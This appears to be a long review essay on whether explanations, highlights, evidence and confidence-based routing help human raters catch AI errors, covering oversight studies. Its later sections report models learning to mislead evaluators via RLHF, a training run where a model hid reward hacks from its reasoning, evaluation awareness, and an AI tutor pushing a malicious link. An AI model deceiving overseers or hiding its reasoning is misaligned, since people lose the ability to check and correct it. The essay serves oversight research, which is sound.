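| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.9% | 56.2% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
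| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures support this only weakly. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. People with the trace made as many correct decisions as people with arguments on both sides, and their sensitivity was about the same.

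The main difference between the two displays was that people with the trace leaned further toward accepting answers. People with both arguments caught more errors, but they also rejected more right answers. Each rate is based on fewer than 100 decisions, so even the 8-point difference in errors caught could be due to chance.

Two other experiments measured how seeing a model's reasoning affects trust. Fernandes and four colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in law school admission tests. Summaries of the AI's reasoning increased trust and made the tool more appealing, but people performed no better than when they saw only the answer. In *Seeing the reasoning*, a fact-checking study of 68 people, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that correct reasoning and cues about the AI's certainty each made people trust the AI more and feel more confident in their decisions.

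People may not prefer the reasoning trace format that best helps them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that 50 participants were better at detecting and locating errors with simpler step-by-step traces than with the formats they preferred.

### Why the results for two-sided explanations differ

Two-sided explanations did best in the entrance-exam study, by the paper's own account. In Si and colleagues' experiment, replacing the single explanation with opposing ones reduced overreliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but it also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right.

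In both experiments, people were less willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw a one-sided explanation. If agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, sensitivity in the fact-checking study was 0.74 with the one-sided explanation and 0.76 with opposing ones. In the entrance-exam study, it was 0.46 and 0.54, respectively.

Whether this greater caution improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. It was right 78% of the time in the fact-checking study and 50% in the other. The table applies each study's acceptance and rejection rates to both levels of AI accuracy.

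| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 78% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, one explanation | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Fact-checking, opposing explanations | 64.5% | 69.3% |
| Entrance exam, argument for the answer | 58.3% | 67.7% |
| Entrance exam, arguments for and against | 60.4% | 64.5% |

In both studies, two-sided explanations give higher accuracy when the AI is right half the time and lower accuracy when it is right 78% of the time, with the break-even point at about 60%. As with the students' highlights, these calculations assume that people would behave the same way if errors became rarer. Two-sided explanations could still be the better choice for an accurate AI if its errors have serious consequences.

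The studies also compared two-sided explanations with different alternatives. Si and colleagues included a group that saw retrieved passages, and this group did at least as well overall as the one given two-sided explanations. The entrance-exam study deliberately gave people no way to check the answer, so it compares two-sided explanations only with other explanations, not with evidence.

Two-sided explanations also depend on the model arguing less convincingly for the wrong side. In the fact-checking study, people most often chose the side that seemed stronger (42% of explained decisions), and in another 27% they adopted a conclusion that both sides supported. Sometimes ChatGPT could not argue for the wrong side and supported the right one instead, which gave the answer away. But it could also invent evidence. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career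 wins. The argument against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, and the argument for it repeated the wrong one just as confidently, so a reader without the source could not tell which was right.

A more capable model might make the true side clearer, or it might make the false side more convincing. Neither experiment tested this, because each used only one model to write the opposing arguments.

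### What carries over to marked words

Most of these experiments tested prose, so they are only indirect evidence about word-level marks. The exception is the experiment with news articles, where highlights increased trust but did not clearly improve accuracy. The highlights appeared together with a readability score, so their separate effect is uncertain.

The shift toward acceptance probably carries over to highlighting. Students who saw source facts highlighted in the model's reasoning accepted more wrong answers, much as people did with the AI explanations of the wildlife articles. Colours that link an answer to its source, like a justification, can make the answer look checked even when the reader hasn't checked it.

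Token-level marks give reviewers the benefit of evidence only if the marks lead them to read it. A link from a word to a short passage on the same page may work better than a citation that most people never open. Highlighting parts of a passage that people are already reading may add little, as Goyal and colleagues found. Si and colleagues also highlighted keywords in the retrieved passages, but they did not test the passages without highlights, so their experiment cannot show whether the highlights helped.

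Marks may be more useful for highlighting pairs of statements that contradict each other. Readers caught some wrong explanations because two statements could not both be true. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting and highlighting such inconsistencies automatically, but they did not test this. In the Brazil example, marking "two thirds" together with the two population figures, rather than marking only "two thirds" as uncertain, would give a reader a calculation to check. This approach cannot help when a wrong answer has a consistent explanation, and people accepted those wrong answers most often.

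## Raters assisted by an AI fact-verifier

In most of the fact-checking experiments, people judged every claim they were shown. But companies that train or monitor language models have far more output than people can check, so they often use other models as raters. People then improve the ratings only where they judge better than the AI rater, and an aid that makes them agree with the AI can remove that advantage.

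In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this problem experimentally, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, might say that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate and could search the web. The researchers scored these ratings against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

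The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 people in the first round, who were recruited online and worked unaided, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised this to 80.6%.

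### Sending only the uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide who should rate each sentence:

1. The AI rater checks the same sentence 50 times. Its output varies because it generates text with some randomness. A program discards outputs in the wrong format, which leaves 33 on average.
2. The most common verdict becomes the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence. With two possible verdicts, the confidence is between 0.5 and 1. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs call a sentence accurate, it is 0.61.
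3. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's rating stands and nobody checks the sentence. Otherwise, several people rate it, and their majority verdict replaces the AI's.

This rule sent 280 sentences (15%) to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time. The gain over using the AI alone depends on how many sentences people receive and how far ahead of the AI they are on them:

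gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

gain = 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016

Overall accuracy therefore rose from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012). People were less accurate than the AI across the whole collection, but they still improved the result because they were more accurate on a group of sentences selected using the AI's confidence.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

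Routing by confidence also means that people never see many of the AI's errors. The published figures imply that the AI gave about 236 wrong ratings, about 111 of them on the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences that nobody checked, so no aid could help people catch them.

### Which parts of the AI's work to show

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 people, one without an aid and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. For a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries, the parts would look like this:

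- Search results: the AI's queries and the pages they returned, with short extracts.
- Evidence: word-for-word quotations that the AI had selected, such as a database entry giving 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g. People who saw evidence always saw the search results too.
- Reasoning: a list of the claims in the sentence, with an explanation of whether the evidence supported each one.
- Verdicts: "accurate" or "inaccurate" for the whole sentence and, when the reasoning was visible, for each claim.
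- Confidence: a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

Eight groups saw different combinations of these parts. The ninth saw two complete fact-checks, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for the groups whose overall results the paper reports in numbers.

| | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | d′ | c |
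|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Search results only | 68.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | – | – | – | – |

The 45% is derived from the other figures in its row. For d′ and c, any rating that matches the AI's verdict counts as accepting it, even if the rater did not see the verdict. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical results give 67.3%, and only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

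Search results with evidence were the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong, so people's sensitivity (d′) rose.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Their sensitivity was only slightly better than with no aid, but they were much more biased toward the AI's verdict. Adding the confidence score as well gave a similar result. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused overreliance (p = 0.042), while the fall in accuracy with the verdict alone was not significant.

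Search results alone and opposing fact-checks neither helped nor hurt significantly. The opposing fact-checks contained twice as much text as the next longest aid, so some people may have ignored them.

The overall advantage of evidence is less certain than it appears from the p-value, because this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Evidence also did significantly better than only two of the other eight aids. Comparing results for right and wrong verdicts gives a stronger reason to prefer evidence, since the harm from reasoning with verdicts was large (p < 0.001) and Si and colleagues had found a similar difference between passages and explanations.

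Jain and colleagues also point out that the AI can find a good source but misread it and reach the wrong verdict. A rater who saw only the source could still reach the right answer, while one who also saw the AI's reasoning might repeat its mistake.

People relied too much on the AI despite warnings and a financial incentive to be accurate. Every aided display included a warning that its contents could be misleading, and the instructions explained that the tool was still learning and made mistakes. In a separate test, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

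The bonus seemed to raise unaided people's accuracy on these harder sentences, from about 61% to 67% (p = 0.049). When people were offered a bonus, evidence no longer gave a significant overall advantage (72.4% compared with 68.9%). None of the aids saved time. People took longest per sentence when they saw only search results, perhaps because they had to look for the relevant parts themselves.

### Combining evidence with routing

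Jain and colleagues reran the evidence version with 264 people to collect several ratings per sentence, which they needed to combine the best aid with routing. On the 280 sentences with uncertain AI ratings, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts were right 84.5% of the time. When these majority verdicts replaced the uncertain AI ratings, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people supplied the verdicts (p = 0.001).

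Here, people and AI together did better than either alone, whereas people working with CriticGPT had covered serious problems no better than CriticGPT did alone. The difference came from routing only some sentences to people, since even people with an aid did worse than the AI across the whole collection. About 167 ratings were still wrong, roughly three-quarters of them on sentences that nobody had checked.

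The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% does not isolate the effect of evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the later experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues invited the whole pool back for a third round, with an average of 471 people in each of four groups. Unaided individuals rated 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the uncertain sentences to these unaided raters gave 90.3% accuracy.

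Showing evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made people significantly less accurate (p = 0.004). On the uncertain sentences, they were right 70.0% of the time with this display and 74.1% without an aid. Jain and colleagues describe leading aids in general as harmful to practised raters, but the same display without the confidence score did not significantly reduce accuracy, so the results clearly show harm for only one version.

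On the uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy had risen by almost 7 percentage points since the ten-group comparison, slightly more than the 6 points that evidence had added in that comparison. Practised raters may have learned to find the kind of source that the display supplied. An aid that does part of the work for a beginner can then simply give a practised rater more to read, and an aid that gives the AI's conclusions can still mislead.

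Practice is one possible explanation, but better raters may also have been more likely to return, and some raters had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime. Whatever the cause, an aid that improves newcomers' accuracy in a single session may not help people who review AI output regularly.

### The same methods on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), whose team again included Jain, tested whether these results held for other kinds of judgment. It used 1,886 questions from nine datasets, including graduate-level science, long reading passages, fact searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be acting deceptively. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the 420 people who answered unaided were online workers without specialist knowledge. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing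 test because the AI already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly.

On 952 test questions from the other eight datasets, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answers were right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, getting four more questions right than the AI alone. The study was far too small to establish a difference of that size.

Xu and colleagues also tried two aids on questions where the AI had low confidence. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked people to answer the rest. It then combined the answers into a final one. The table gives individual accuracy on 122 test questions. The AI alone answered 37.7% of them correctly.

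| | All 122 questions | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likely answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two suggested answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance, although people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without the aid. When the AI's own answer was wrong, people adopted one of the two suggestions 61% of the time, and only 22% of those adopted answers were correct.

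The two suggestions also seem to have made people's mistakes more alike. Majority voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% for people without an aid, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% for people with the two answers, which cut the aid's advantage from about 10 points to about 3. But voting still added 9 points with Jain and colleagues' evidence display. The tasks were very different and 122 questions is a small sample, but the result resembles the code-review experiment, in which reviewers who started from the same automated review found fewer distinct issues.

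Splitting questions helped with fact searches, where people could look up each fact separately, but it failed on every deception question. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The AI fact-verifier split the transcript into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

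In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of harm in a larger study with similar aids. They collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about deception, unsafe plans or factual accuracy. One aid offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without showing the AI's confidence. The other split the question into smaller ones, most of which the AI had already answered.

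Overall, people's majority answers were right 62.5% of the time without an aid, 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. These averages are similar because large losses on some questions largely offset gains on others. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the possible answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. On questions the AI got right, it rose by 7.3 points with the possible answers and 11.5 points with the smaller questions.

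Listing alternative answers did not solve the problem. On one set of deception questions, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because Shi and colleagues' records do not show that they assigned people to the aids at random. Also, the models that produced the aids could not search the web, whereas the models that produced the AI answers used for comparison could do so for two of the datasets. On one of those two datasets, a set of fact searches, the possible answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points.

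Xu and colleagues may have seen no such fall because they tested the aids only on questions where the AI was unsure. When the AI was wrong on these questions, people without an aid answered only 19.3% correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### Why routing gained so little

The formula for the gain from routing explains much of the difference between the studies. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences. On Xu and colleagues' 122 uncertain questions, people's majority answers were right 35.2% of the time and the AI's 37.7%, so sending all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

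The original result held for the most similar task, fact searches. People beat the AI on the uncertain questions (45% compared with 30%), and routing raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues had found. The gain was only three questions out of 180, but a plausible reason for it is that all 12 of the fact searches that people got right and the AI got wrong were simple lookups, such as finding the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve.

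On most other tasks, people could have corrected some of the AI's errors, but its confidence did not show which ones. Across the 952 questions, people were right and the AI wrong on 85, so a perfect routing rule would have reached 77.8% accuracy. Xu and colleagues' rule sent only nine of the 85 to people. The AI's average confidence on the other 76 was 0.70, well above the threshold for sending a question to people. Even a threshold tuned on the test answers would have reached only 69.5%.

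Confidence did no better than guessing on the deception transcripts, where its separation score was about 0.5. Yet a third of the 85 questions that only people got right came from these transcripts.

Shi and colleagues had the same problem. Perfect routing between unaided people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. This was even though the rule used for each combination was the one that did best on the test questions, which should have inflated the results.

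One task was to decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan. On 39 unsafe plans that people judged correctly, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers gave the same wrong decision, so a rule based on agreement among those answers kept Sonnet's decision. Highlights based on generation probabilities miss confident errors in the same way.

Neither of the later studies retested the aid that had worked best, which was search results and quotations without the AI's proposed answers. Both studies showed people those answers, and their results agree with Jain and colleagues' finding that an AI's conclusions can mislead the people checking it. The studies don't show whether evidence alone would help people with science questions or deceptive transcripts.

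### Verdicts on claims instead of marks on words

None of these three studies tested marks on individual words. Jain and colleagues came closest by showing a verdict for each claim, which told people which part of a sentence the AI considered false. These verdicts always appeared with the AI's reasoning and its verdict on the whole sentence, so their separate effect can't be determined from the experiment. An error highlight also gives the AI's conclusion about part of a text, so it could plausibly cause the same overreliance, but a reader might find it easier to check than a verdict on a whole sentence.

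For deceptive transcripts, Xu and colleagues suggest highlighting suspicious passages while keeping the full conversation visible, so that people can judge the assistant's behaviour in context. They have not tested this. The highlights would also have to be based on a better signal than the model's confidence in its answer, which failed on these transcripts.

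## Consequences for oversight that relies on people reading explanations

Some designs for scalable oversight have a person judge AI work by reading marks, critiques or arguments that an AI has produced. The person might approve code, rate answers that developers will use for training, or decide whether an agent may carry out a plan. People can catch errors this way only if four conditions hold:

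- The display marks the errors that matter.
- The reader can confirm a mark with less effort than redoing the task.
- The display does not fail in the same places as the model.
- The display stays informative when developers train the model on the reader's approval.

The user studies mostly tested the first two. They showed people fixed outputs, and nobody was training the models to win those people's approval.

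### Marking the errors that matter

As a model improves, a larger share of the marks on its output will be false alarms, even if the error detector stays the same. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong items and 10% of sound ones. If w is the share of items that are wrong:

share of flags that are right = 0.8w / (0.8w + 0.1(1 − w))

The table gives the results for 1,000 items.

| | 20% of items wrong | 1% of items wrong |
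|---|---|---|
| Wrong items flagged | 160 | 8 |
| Sound items flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 7.5% |
| Wrong items not flagged | 40 | 2 |

A reviewer has good reason to investigate every flag when 20% of items are wrong, because 67% of the flags point to real errors. If the share of wrong items falls to 1%, only about one flag in 13 does. To keep the figure at 67%, the detector would have to flag just 0.4% of correct items, about 1/25 of its previous rate.

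A reviewer could still find eight of the ten errors by checking the 107 flagged items instead of all 1,000. But people may stop checking carefully after a long run of false alarms, as did the programmers who dismissed generation-probability highlights as noise. The example also probably overstates how well the detector would perform, because the errors that a better model still makes are likely harder to detect.

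A detector can also have a high average detection rate and still miss many serious errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong items are dangerous. A detector that flagged 150 of the 180 minor errors but only 10 of the 20 dangerous ones would still find 80% overall. Researchers therefore need to count serious errors separately, as the translation studies did with planted errors.

Omissions can be serious too, such as a missing warning, and they leave no word to mark, although a written critique can name them.

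### Confirming a mark with less effort than redoing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that reports there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding a path could require searching the whole maze, but checking one only requires following it and looking for walls. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

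If checking were perfect, even a poor AI could help. The person would accept its right answers and solve the remaining problems alone:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. On tasks too hard for people, their accuracy without the AI would be close to zero, so checking its answers would hardly raise the number of right ones. Checking would still let them reject wrong answers, which is often what an overseer most needs to do.

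Highlighted text sometimes lets a reader check an AI's answer without reading anything else. If asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that an AI has wrongly classified as positive. The highlights fall on early praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights alone seem to support the wrong answer, so the reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

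Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that 24 of the explanations did not allow verification, including all five that highlighted words in a text. Of these 24, 21 did not lead to complementary performance. The other three did, but people did as well with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The remaining five explanations, which did allow verification, all led to complementary performance.

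Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, so knowing the results could have influenced their judgment of which explanations allowed verification. Later experiments give the theory some independent support. For example, links between a medical summary and the patient's notes helped people find mismatches, while colours linking a number to an arithmetic problem could not show that the multiplication was wrong.

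Sometimes checking an explanation can confirm that an answer is right but can't show that it is wrong. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, another path may still work. Similarly, a claim may be true even if its citation doesn't support it, so a reviewer who rejects every claim with a bad citation will reject some true ones.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because a justification invented afterwards is still useful if the reader can check it. They accept that a faithful explanation may help people find faults in a model or predict how it will behave in new situations. Overseers often need to do both, so faithfulness matters more to them than to someone checking one answer.

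### When people choose to check

Even a reader who could verify an answer may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice, often unconscious, in which people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against the benefit of being right. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

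Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time.

- Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but had no clear effect in smaller ones. Small mazes were easy enough to solve that the highlight saved little effort.
- Writing the path out as directions ("left, up, right") made it harder to check. People relied on wrong suggestions more than they did with a highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
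- A display that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall eliminated overreliance. Only 15 people saw it, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could still be several per cent.
- Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer reduced overreliance.
- People placed a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

These experiments are better evidence than a comparison of published studies because the researchers varied how much effort checking took but kept the task the same. But whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly crossed a wall, so people never saw a convincing explanation for a wrong exit. The blue path was in effect an oracle highlight. A false medical claim, however, can come with an explanation that has no visible fault, and checking that explanation may take as much knowledge as answering the question.

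The cost-benefit account also suggests that people will check less as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error sets the reader back the equivalent of 20 minutes' work. If 20% of answers are wrong, a check saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes. If 1% are wrong, it saves about 10 seconds, and the reader does better to accept the answer without checking it. Checking breaks even at an error rate of just over 6%.

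That choice is sensible for the reader but may be bad for other people. A missed security flaw, for example, could harm thousands of users and barely affect the reader. An organisation that wants people to keep checking has to reward them for it or make it very quick. Money alone may not be enough, since raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study could earn a bonus for accuracy and still followed wrong AI reasoning.

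Fok and Weld propose judging a person's reliance on an AI by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, regardless of how the case turned out. A person who is right 60% of the time should usually defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. By this standard, reviewers could act reasonably and still catch none of the AI's errors.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Much research suggests that adding a person to a capable AI often makes decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

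Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task and to reduce it when the AI was better. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is at least as capable as the person checking it.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a newer meta-analysis in which AI agents find studies, extract results and update the estimate as more research appears. The estimated average loss is 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the newer estimate is not good evidence that combinations have become worse.

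Both averages use a demanding comparison, in which a team that does better than the person alone still counts as a loss if the AI alone would have done better. They also cover many kinds of task and do not isolate the effect of explanations.

For oversight, overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong and two of those catastrophic, a reviewer who stops both catastrophes but wrongly overturns ten sound decisions lowers accuracy from 98% to 97.2%. Most people would still want that reviewer. The meta-analyses are therefore stronger evidence against giving a person the final say on every routine decision than against having people look for dangerous ones. Jain and colleagues avoided much of the loss by sending people only the sentences the AI was unsure about.

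### Displays that fail where the model fails

Two imperfect checks work well together only if they miss different errors. Suppose a detector misses 20% of errors. A reader corrects every error it flags and also searches the unflagged text, but misses half of the errors there, so 10% of all errors get through. If the errors the detector misses are also the most convincing ones, the reader might miss 90% of them, and 18% of all errors would get through.

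Explanations based on generation probabilities are especially likely to miss errors, because the probabilities come from the same model that made the error. If the model has firmly learned something false, the error will often be unmarked and fluently worded, so neither the display nor the text gives the reader a reason to doubt it.

A second language model isn't necessarily an independent check either, because it may have learned from much of the same text and may misread a source in the same way. Checks that use different information are more likely to be independent. Unit tests depend on what a program does when it runs, and a retrieved source can contradict an answer however confident the model was. Software that copies a figure directly from a table eliminates transcription errors. Each of these checks has gaps, such as a special case that no test covers, but those gaps are less likely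 to coincide with the model's errors.

Another weakness of displays based on a model's written reasoning is that they cannot mark a faulty step the model leaves out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) warned that people may catch fewer problems by reading outputs and reasoning as more of the work happens inside the model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

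### Training on the reader's approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then makes highly rated outputs more likely. People can rate an output highly because it is correct or only because it looks correct, and you can't tell which from the ratings alone.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained with RLHF on question-answering and programming tasks learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong. The models had not been instructed to mislead anyone.

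To find out whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models with a perfect one, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every unit test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not improved the explanations, so they were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure".

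Approval was therefore a poor guide to correctness. Training for approval made wrong answers more persuasive, and people did not recognise the right answers that came from training for correctness. The perfect reward requires already knowing the correct answer, so it is unavailable where scalable oversight would be most useful.

A Google training run shows that written reasoning can become less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions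 that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and that number had risen in line with those features, to 126, a reader would have found about 89 mentioned in the reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. The reader might have concluded that the model was cheating less, even though unmentioned shortcuts had risen from about 11 to 46.

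In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

No comparable experiment has trained a model against token-level marks, but some displays look more vulnerable to such training than others. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model writes its own tags, so training for approval could favour tags that reassure readers. Training also changes generation probabilities. Simhi and colleagues found that tuning models to follow instructions made them more certain when they were wrong, so marks based on those probabilities would miss more errors. A separate detector is safer as long as developers don't reward the model for avoiding its marks. If they do, the model could learn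 to write errors that the detector misses.

Developers can also select for reassurance without training on it, by choosing the display users rate most helpful. In the translation studies, these ratings did not match the number of errors people caught. To keep a display informative, developers therefore need to judge it by the share of errors people catch with it and leave at least one detector out of training, even though that detector's marks could help improve the model.

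### Debate before a human judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. The debate is meant to expose errors that the judge would not find alone. It is better than highlighting individual words at finding the errors that matter, because each side gains most by attacking the claim on which the answer depends. Each side can also point out what the other has left out.

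It is less clear whether the judge can confirm the criticism. Suppose the AI in the maze example has to say which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. Fok and Weld predict that showing the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. Showing the shortest path to every exit would let the person compare them directly. Debate could provide such a comparison if each side had to produce evidence that the judge could inspect.

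Without that evidence, the judge has to choose between two persuasive texts. Fok and Weld's list of experiments includes one by Parrish and colleagues, in which people read arguments about questions on long documents. Fok and Weld judged that the arguments did not allow verification, and there was no complementary performance, which is when people and AI together do better than either alone. In a similar task by Bowman and colleagues, people used an interactive explanation. Fok and Weld judged that it did allow verification, and there was complementary performance.

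The two-sided explanations in the fact-checking experiments mostly made people more cautious. But neither side could respond to the other, so those results are weak evidence about longer debates where each side can challenge the other's quotations.

Debate also depends on the two sides having different blind spots. If both are copies of a model that has learned a false claim, both may leave it unchallenged. Training them to win also rewards them for persuading the judge, much as training on human ratings rewards persuading the raters. The opponent is supposed to counteract this by exposing persuasive but false arguments, which works only if false arguments are easier to expose than to make and the judge can follow the rebuttal.

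### Turning internal activity into text

Other tools bypass what the model writes and describe its internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that uses three copies of a language model:

1. The first processes some text as usual. The tool records its activations, the numbers that it computes internally.
2. The second turns an activation into a written description.
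3. The third tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.

Training rewards the second and third copies for reconstructing the activation accurately. A description that leaves out important information should make this harder. The reward does not depend on the human reader's approval, which removes one incentive to produce reassuring text. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

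The tool can reveal things that are absent from the model's written output, which a display based on that output could not show. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that Claude had recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was below 1% on ordinary conversations.

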